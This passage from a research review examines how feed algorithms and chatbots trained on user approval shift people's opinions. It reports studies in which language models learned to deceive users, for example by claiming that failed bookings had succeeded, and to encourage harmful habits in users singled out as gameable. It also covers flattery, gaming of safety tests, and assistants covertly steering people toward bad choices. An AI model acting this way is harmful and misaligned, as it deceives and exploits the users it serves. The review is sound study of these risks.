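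The researchers checked this with the extension, which could record the chronological feed even for people using the algorithmic one. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way at the start. This is good evidence that using the algorithm changed what people would see even with it turned off. But only some participants ran the extension, so the size of the change is uncertain.

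The study is weaker evidence that the followed accounts kept opinions from changing back. Someone who has come to distrust Zelensky may keep that opinion even if she never sees another post about him. To separate the two explanations, researchers could switch the algorithm off for all participants and, for a random half, also remove the accounts those participants had followed since it was switched on.

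The people who started on the chronological feed may also have been unusual. They had chosen it, and they were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match more closely on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people chose and how they reacted to it.

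Their explanation fits some earlier experiments in which people left a platform, and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The 2020 feed experiment could not rule out that Facebook's algorithm had changed people's politics before the experiment began, but none of this evidence establishes that it had.

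### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only one kind of post, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. The experiment ran without X's cooperation. A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For you" feed, and a language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

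The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days without any change, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

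People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (−4.79 to −0.17). The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), reports a shift of more than two points, with no detectable difference between the parties. The researchers compare this shift to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they used the feed, but they reported no difference in these emotions at the end of the experiment.

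Removing something from a feed can therefore change attitudes, at least briefly. This is consistent with Gauthier and colleagues' explanation. The extension moved hostile posts down even when they came from accounts the person followed, and a chronological feed would have kept them.

The researchers measured these feelings only one day after the experiment, so they may not have lasted. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. About a quarter of the people who passed the other checks had too little politics in their feeds to qualify, and the effect on them would presumably be smaller.

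### Opinions, wants and rewards

Unlike the simulations, these experiments provide evidence that a real feed changed real people. It is harder to tell whether it changed what they want. A woman who sees post after post about burglaries may come to believe that crime is rising and make it her top concern, even though she wants to be safe just as much as before. In the formula for expected utility, P would have changed but not U. The shift in opinions about the Trump investigations could also be a change in beliefs alone. Feelings towards the other party are harder to reduce to beliefs, but a two-degree shift the day after a one-week intervention is weak evidence of a lasting change in values.

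Party support, which is probably closer to people's deeper commitments, did not change on X. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. That is plausible, but seven weeks of data cannot confirm it. If people keep following the same activists for years, the effect might grow, or it might fade as they lose interest.

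The results also do not show that X's algorithm increased engagement by changing people's opinions. People who switched it on used X more than those who did not, but the algorithm also showed them more entertainment, and its posts had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. A more entertaining feed could keep people on X without changing their politics. To support Russell's claim, researchers would have to show that users engaged more because their opinions had changed, and that training had favoured recommendations for this reason.

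Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, which promotes whatever political content gets the most attention. On X in 2023, that content was more conservative. Elsewhere, the same kind of ranking might push people to the left. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022, so the shift does not necessarily reflect his wishes.

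The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues also does not settle whether hostility increases engagement. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement probably spreads some hostile posts along with other political ones. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, and moving them up or down the feed had no statistically significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted. The experiment could have missed small effects, since the group that saw more hostile posts reposted at about twice the rate of its control group, 1.07 against 0.52 per cent, and even this difference was not significant.

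Neither experiment on X tested whether people approved of the change in themselves. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 per cent said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience. X users who wanted to undo the algorithm's influence could go back to the chronological feed, but on the evidence from 2023 they would also have to decide which of the accounts they follow to keep.

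## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot writes its own text for one reader at a time, whereas a feed chooses among posts that other people have written. Developers can train the chatbot on whether that reader approved, which gives it much the same incentive as a recommender trained on clicks. Training then rewards whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button, which can include flattery and lies as well as good advice.

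Developers have usually relied on paid annotators to judge a chatbot's answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that companies are also interested in ratings from ordinary users because the ratings cost nothing, satisfied users are good for business, and a chatbot trained on user ratings can adapt to each person. This adaptation also makes users easier to exploit than annotators. A user tells the chatbot about her worries and opinions and then rates its answer herself, so the chatbot can learn tricks that work on users like her. It generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

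### How ratings change a model

Training on users' ratings works as a loop:

1. The company collects conversations that users have rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. Engineers adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the approved ones and less likely to write answers like the others.
3. The company releases the adjusted model, and users rate its new answers.
4. Engineers train the model again on the new ratings, and so on.

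A chatbot trained on its users' approval can learn to flatter without being shown how. Its answers vary at random, and some are slightly warmer than others. If users prefer the warmer ones, the next version writes warmer answers on average, and users rate the warmest of those highest in the following round.

Williams and colleagues ran this loop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers took the probability p(k) that a simulated user gave to each rating k, and used the average:

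r = Σ k · p(k)

For example, a 50 per cent chance of an 8, a 30 per cent chance of a 7 and a 20 per cent chance of a 4 give a rating of 6.9. From each batch of 160 conversations, the researchers labelled the ten highest-rated thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated thumbs-down. They then updated the model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

### What the model learned

The researchers used about 128,000 opening messages, which another model had written, in four settings:

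| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A personal problem, such as gambling, drinking or violence | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | Hide that the booking had failed, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky act | A question about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
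| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The original model behaved well almost everywhere, though it already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes handled the risky acts badly. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards wondered about taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called this a temporary loan and praised her for being proactive.

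In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and simulated users who heard about the error tended to give low ratings. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it raised doubts about the plan instead, such as by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Google's Gemma-2 models also became more harmful after the same training, including the largest, which is more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B.

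### Singling out a few users

At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would give a higher rating to a hard truth, so the researchers left only a few of the therapy users gameable. The chatbot received notes on each user's background, which suggested that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

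Some invented ratings show why this pays. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and caution 8. The average ratings are then:

Caution for everyone: 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92

Encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14

Encouragement for gameable users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

Singling out the gameable users raises the average rating by only 0.1, which a company could easily overlook. But the training method selects the individual conversations with the highest ratings, including those rated 9.

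The model also learned to target gameable users when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up test with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It often made mistakes, and behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

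Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and having another model discard harmful conversations. These remedies helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the model influenced users in subtler ways or did better on safety tests without behaving much better. Standard sycophancy tests were little help in finding the problem, since the model that had learned to target 2 per cent of users scored no worse on them than the original model.

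### Simulated ratings and real ones

The study's main limit is that the researchers invented the users and designed some of them to reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore tests whether training on approval can teach a model to give such answers despite its safety training, but not how many real people would reward them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are also artificial, such as a booking tool that never works and risky acts that always turn out pleasant.

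They reply that they wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, and that the 2 per cent result means only a few people need to rate answers this way. Real people do like agreement, judge advice before its consequences appear and fail to see what a chatbot has done in the background. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether their answers were correct. Repeating their own experiment on real users would be expensive and, in settings like therapy, hard to justify. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the claim that the behaviour can emerge. But real users rarely rate anything, and a company's data might contain too few ratings from vulnerable people for the model to learn the pattern.

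In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 other models, again with simulated users, half of them gameable. Their training method compares several answers to the same message, so a model can only learn from behaviour it already produces fairly often. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others. This difference tended to be smaller for larger models in therapy talk (rank correlation with size −0.84), but greater for larger models when the subject was risky acts or politics (0.81 and 0.72).

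The researchers attributed the reversal to the different cues in each setting. In therapy talk, the instructions said that the model was a therapist and that some users were vulnerable, and larger models were better at treating this as a reason for caution. In the setting with risky acts, the only sign that a user wanted approval was their writing style, which larger models were also better at picking up. When the researchers recast the chatbot in that setting as a therapist, larger models were no longer clearly worse. Size alone did not prevent harm in therapy talk, where two mid-sized models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots.

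All 11 models were small, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and several years old by 2026. The basic result of Williams and colleagues has held up in these other models, but it depends heavily on the situation. Neither study tested models like those most people now use.

Meta has tried a version of this training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would get a heart reaction. They then trained the chatbot using these predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, with at least a million messages for each. A moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and a high weight by 28 per cent. Users give hearts to about one answer in a thousand, so the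 larger increase means one extra heart for every 3,600 or so answers.

The chatbot became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent with the moderate weight and 16 per cent with the high one. It also started to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

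In the simulated advice conversations of Eshuijs and colleagues, by contrast, asking the user questions raised the ratings. Hearts and satisfaction ratings are different measures, but the conflicting results are a reason not to trust simulated users on the details. The goodbyes also show that a chatbot trained on approval does not always try to keep people talking. They are not evidence that anyone made a worse decision. Users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude have tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, which is more worrying in that respect.

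### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which the model applauded acute psychotic episodes. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

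OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

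A simple sum shows how a new reward can tip the balance. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins:

Frank: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

Flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If user ratings make up 40 per cent of the total score, the flattering answer scores 0.72 and the other scores 0.68. The two answers score the same when user ratings have a weight of one third. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's posts do not give the real weights.

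It is unclear how new the use of ratings was. OpenAI wrote in its first post that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach its models, and in its second that the update had introduced an additional signal based on them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way. Both posts can be true if OpenAI had used the ratings before, but not as a direct reward.

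User approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The model had been trained partly to win approval, so users' approval was poor evidence that it was any better.

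Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reports a harsher view from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who said OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". OpenAI's posts support the narrower claim that the company rewarded user approval in training and looked at usage patterns, among other things, when it tested the update. OpenAI does not describe rewarding the model for time spent in the app.

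### What developers changed and what they measure

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the impressions of expert testers and let volunteers try some models early. It did not promise to stop training on ratings, but in its first post it said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This might help, since people may come to regret advice that pleased them at the time. But as with recommenders, a reward that depends on how users feel later also gives the system an incentive to change them.

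By 2026, developers were reporting large reductions in sycophancy. In October, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and said GPT-5 was more than two thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-check on a personal website. The two companies' figures are not comparable, because each company measured its new models against its own older ones.

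Outside researchers have also found improvements. Digital Trends mentions a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. By then, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over harm they attribute to GPT-4o. Those claims are unproven and not limited to the few days of the April update.

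Users still disagree about whether ChatGPT flatters them. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT in one conversation that social media had made people happier, and in another that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT answered the first claim with "I agree with part of that" and the second with "Broadly, yes", and qualified both. The second claim may be better supported, so one pair of answers proves little. Sycophancy is hard to measure because a tester needs to know how the model would have answered someone who stated no opinion.

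Some tests look for manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends work behind the published safety results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. A low score on any of these tests does not show whether a company still trains on its users' ratings. Williams and colleagues' results also suggest that an average score could miss a model that misbehaves with only a few people.

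### Manipulation that nobody intended

OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and nothing in its posts suggests that anyone there wanted the model to flatter people. Even so, a user called the behaviour manipulation in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on the company's forum. Flattery can be more than a defect when a model is trained on ratings, because the training can favour responses that mislead people in ways they like. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos light because of a defect pleases its owner but doesn't manipulate him. Suppose, though, that the manufacturer makes scales that vary at random and keeps producing whichever ones customers return least. If those are the ones that read light, they are on sale because they mislead people pleasantly.

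Carroll and colleagues judge intent by whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The experiments by Williams and colleagues come close to running this test. The same training taught the chatbot to encourage users who rewarded encouragement and to give sensible advice to those who did not, even when the only other difference between the groups was their favourite colour. If the researchers had swapped the two groups' ratings, training would presumably have produced the opposite behaviour. The finished model by itself would fail the test, as a ranking model with frozen settings might, because it would keep encouraging people who like red even after they started giving it low ratings.

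Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and its reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user. The researchers treat this as weak evidence of intent, because the reasoning a model writes may not be what produces its answer.

The evidence for GPT-4o is thinner. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its posts include no comparison of versions with and without the thumbs-up reward. Meta's researchers did make such a comparison, and the goodbyes became more common as the weight on hearts increased. But a needless goodbye is hardly manipulation. To count as manipulation, a behaviour that training has favoured for its effect on ratings must also involve something like trickery, pressure or exploiting a weakness. Lying about a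 failed booking qualifies on most accounts, as does telling a gambler that his luck is about to turn. The flattery of April 2025 is a borderline case. Many users saw through it within days, but someone who believed its praise for a bad business plan would have a stronger claim to have been manipulated.

Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than the older term "feedback tampering", because tampering suggests deeper and more lasting changes, for instance in preferences or values. Their simulated gamblers already wanted to gamble before the chatbot encouraged them. Real people might change more after talking to a flattering chatbot for weeks, and researchers have since tested sycophantic chatbots in a three-week trial.

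## Experiments on how chatbots change values and choices

In the three-week trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), researchers told a chatbot to agree with people but did not tell it to change what they wanted. Other experiments, in which researchers told chatbots to change people's opinions, purchases or moral judgments, indicate what an advertiser or a political campaign could achieve with a chatbot. Experiments without such instructions indicate what may happen to ordinary users when nobody is trying to influence them.

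### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker for a buyer with a fixed budget, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products were a probable scam, a model the buyer couldn't afford, and one that looked cheap but had subscription fees. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, discussed them with an AI assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

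The researchers assigned each person one of three assistants, all running on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user's interests. The second had a hidden aim of steering the user to one harmful option. The researchers told it that it would earn 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

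The table gives the percentage of decisions in which people changed their favourite option for the worse or for the better:

| Assistant | Products: worse | Products: better | Emotional: worse | Emotional: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3 | 31.7 | 12.8 | 28.2 |
| Hidden aim | 61.4 | 5.3 | 42.3 | 11.7 |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6 | 4.4 | 41.5 | 13.0 |

Switching from one harmful option to another also counts as a change for the worse. The list of tactics made little difference, so a company could build such an assistant without a psychologist's help.

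Part of the gap between the groups comes from the neutral assistant's good advice. For products, the average rating of the good option rose from 6.22 to 7.22 with the neutral assistant and fell from 6.41 to 5.81 with the second assistant. The neutral assistant's help accounts for 1.0 of the 1.6-point difference between these changes. The harm is clearer in the ratings of the option that the second assistant secretly promoted, which rose by 1.5 points with that assistant and by 0.2 with the neutral one. A group that thought about the decisions without an assistant would have been a better baseline for both.

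Few people complained of being steered. In their comments on the product decisions, 13 per cent of those with the second assistant and 29 per cent of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

The participants were choosing for an imaginary buyer whose needs and budget did not change. The assistants therefore probably changed participants' beliefs about which product would suit that buyer, rather than what participants wanted for themselves. Nobody spent any money, and the researchers did not check whether the changes lasted.

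### Arguing against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or a leading AI model instructed to persuade them by providing information. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

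The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI still did better than every group, as these percentage-point differences show:

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
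| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were. But the limit reduced words, speed and claims together, so it does not isolate the effect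 of the claims.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser about Save the Children and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group's, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

### Moral judgments in Hong Kong

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 people at the University of Hong Kong and analysed the answers of 53. Participants rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After rating each of four events, participants discussed it with a chatbot for five minutes. After rating each of the other four, they talked to a different chatbot about something harmless, such as whether they preferred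 cats or dogs. They rated each event again after the conversation that followed it, and 47 of them rated all eight again 14 to 16 days later.

The researchers instructed the chatbot to influence people, and they published the instructions. The chatbot was to lower a person's rating if their first rating was above five and raise it if it was below five. It was to appear neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing.

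The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot was instructed to push them. Among the 47 people who returned, ratings of events the chatbot tried to excuse fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 people had rated any discussed event low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter view. Their ratings of those events rose from 3.19 to 4.44 right after the conversation, and to 4.67 two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but they found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

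Part of the change may be a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. Someone who happens to give an unusually high rating today will probably give a lower one next time, whether or not a chatbot intervenes. Because the first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed, this drift goes in the same direction as the persuasion.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the undiscussed events into those people first rated above five and those they first rated below. Neither group's ratings changed during the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the next two weeks, ratings of the undiscussed events that began above five fell significantly, while ratings of the discussed events did not fall significantly further. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. It also means that ratings of the undiscussed events were moving closer to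 those of the discussed events, so the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking. The check compares each rating with the one before it, but not the third with the first, which would show how much of the effect survived.

The participants judged particular events, although the paper's title refers to moral values. Their views on how severely to punish the people involved changed little and inconsistently, which would be surprising if their values had shifted in general.

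### Persuasion or manipulation

By most definitions, the assistants with a hidden aim manipulated people. They posed as helpers while steering people towards options that were bad for them, and they were instructed to consider the weaknesses associated with each user's personality.

It is harder to decide whether the AI persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also manipulated people. They mostly made factual claims, and persuading people by giving them reasons they can weigh requires something like that. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Participants could weigh the claims, but they had little chance of checking 37 of them in 14 minutes.

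Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why making more claims persuades more people, but their data cannot distinguish between them. First, each claim may add a little weight. Second, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Either would be ordinary persuasion if the claims were true. Third, people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without considering each one. A chatbot that persuades people this way exploits a mental shortcut, which on some accounts is manipulation even if every claim is accurate.

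A campaign would be manipulating voters if it kept whichever chatbot won the most votes, knowing that the chatbot made things up. A falsehood that is accidental is not manipulation. The people who build and deploy these chatbots therefore have more control over whether the chatbots deceive voters than voters do.

The chatbot in Hong Kong falls between these cases. It was instructed to raise relevant considerations, such as whether the harm could be undone or what pressure the person was under. These are reasons a thoughtful friend might mention. But the chatbot chose them to oppose whatever the participant had said first, while claiming to be neutral. If covertness is what makes influence manipulative, the chatbot manipulated people. Participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they were unaware of the manipulation. That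 is weak evidence, since a person can find a chatbot convincing and still notice which way it is arguing.

### A thinking partner that gives no advice

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied chatbot conversations designed to avoid persuasion. They asked 200 American adults to read three real dilemmas in turn and write advice for the person facing each one. After each dilemma, participants completed a questionnaire on how important various values were to them. For the second dilemma only, the researchers randomly assigned participants either to discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or to read a fixed text of considerations generated by the same three models. The researchers instructed the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to recommend anything, and they did not name any values in the instructions.

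The questionnaire divides values into those that concern a person's own interests, such as success and independence, and those that concern relations with others, such as tradition and care. People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to their own interests than people who had read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three chatbots shifted people's values in much the same direction. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference was close to zero.

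The control group had also read AI-generated considerations, so reading such text does not explain the result. The chatbots may have focused more on personal interests during the conversation, or talking may have led people to think more about those interests. Either way, the change seems to have been a by-product of the conversation. Participants also reused words and ideas from their own conversations in the advice they wrote.

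Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting values from those active while she makes a judgment, and think the chatbots affected the second kind. Such a change would soon pass but could have lasting consequences. A woman who discusses a job offer with a chatbot might accept the job that evening and find the next morning that she cares more about staying near her family. However, the participants were advising strangers and may think differently about their own decisions.

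### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot that supported whatever view the user expressed, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, a challenging one that offered counterarguments, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

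People usually prefer to seek personal advice from close friends and family rather than from a chatbot. This preference was weaker among people who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they did not spend less time with other people.

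Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that social satisfaction fell because effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge one another. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the drop in social satisfaction, but the calculation relies on correlations and cannot show that the narrower gap caused the drop. The researchers had also labelled the satisfaction measure as exploratory in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

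A separate experiment with 592 people supports this finding. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough.

These comparisons are with a neutral chatbot, so they measure the effect of sycophancy rather than the effect of using a chatbot. They also do not show whether people would approve of the change. When the researchers let another 500 people try all three styles, 55 per cent preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objective advice.

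### Choosing a chatbot again

In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so some participants did not get the kind they had chosen. Participants were told which kind of partner they had and exchanged messages with it for five minutes. Both kinds of partner had instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

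Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had asked for a human. Only those who had asked for the AI rated its support as better than a human's. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Shi and colleagues conclude that each choice of AI makes the next one more likely, and that people are gradually redirected away from human connection.

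Someone who tries something, likes it and chooses it again has often just learned more about it. Before their conversations, participants on average expected humans to be more supportive than AI, though also more judgmental. Suppose a man expects 3 points of comfort out of 7 from a chatbot and 5 from a person, and the chatbot gives him 4.5. He still thinks a person would be better, but he now has good reason to turn to the chatbot when his friends are asleep. His beliefs about the chatbot have changed, but he wants the same comfort as before. He also has another option, which increases his agency.

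This account would explain why people who had wanted a human became more willing to use the AI without finding it superior. It also fits the finding about personal conversations, since someone who asks a chatbot about history learns little about how well it would comfort them. Participants rated their partner on the same qualities before and after talking, so the experiment can test whether the people whose opinion of the AI improved most also became the most willing to choose it.

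Learning explains the move away from humans less well, because a month with a chatbot teaches people very little about their friends. The result may partly reflect the question, since a measure of preference between humans and AI counts any shift toward AI as a shift away from humans. But people may also feel less need to talk to a friend about something they have already discussed with a chatbot, or find friends less satisfying by comparison, as the sycophancy trial suggests.

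Accurate learning can still be incomplete. After five pleasant minutes, the man knows how the chatbot makes him feel that evening, but not whether its advice is good or what happens to a friendship when he stops confiding in his friend. If he later wanted his friends' support and found they had drifted away, he would have fewer options than when he started, which would be a loss of agency. If he kept returning to the chatbot while wishing he didn't, the problem would be self-control, as with social media users who set limits on their own screen time.

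So far, the evidence favours learning, or an acquired taste, over lost agency. Shi and colleagues asked people which partner they would choose, and the human listeners in their short experiments were strangers, who are a poor substitute for friends. In the sycophancy trial, time spent with other people did not fall. A stronger test would take the chatbot away after a month and record whether people went back to confiding in friends as much as before.

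### How long the effects last

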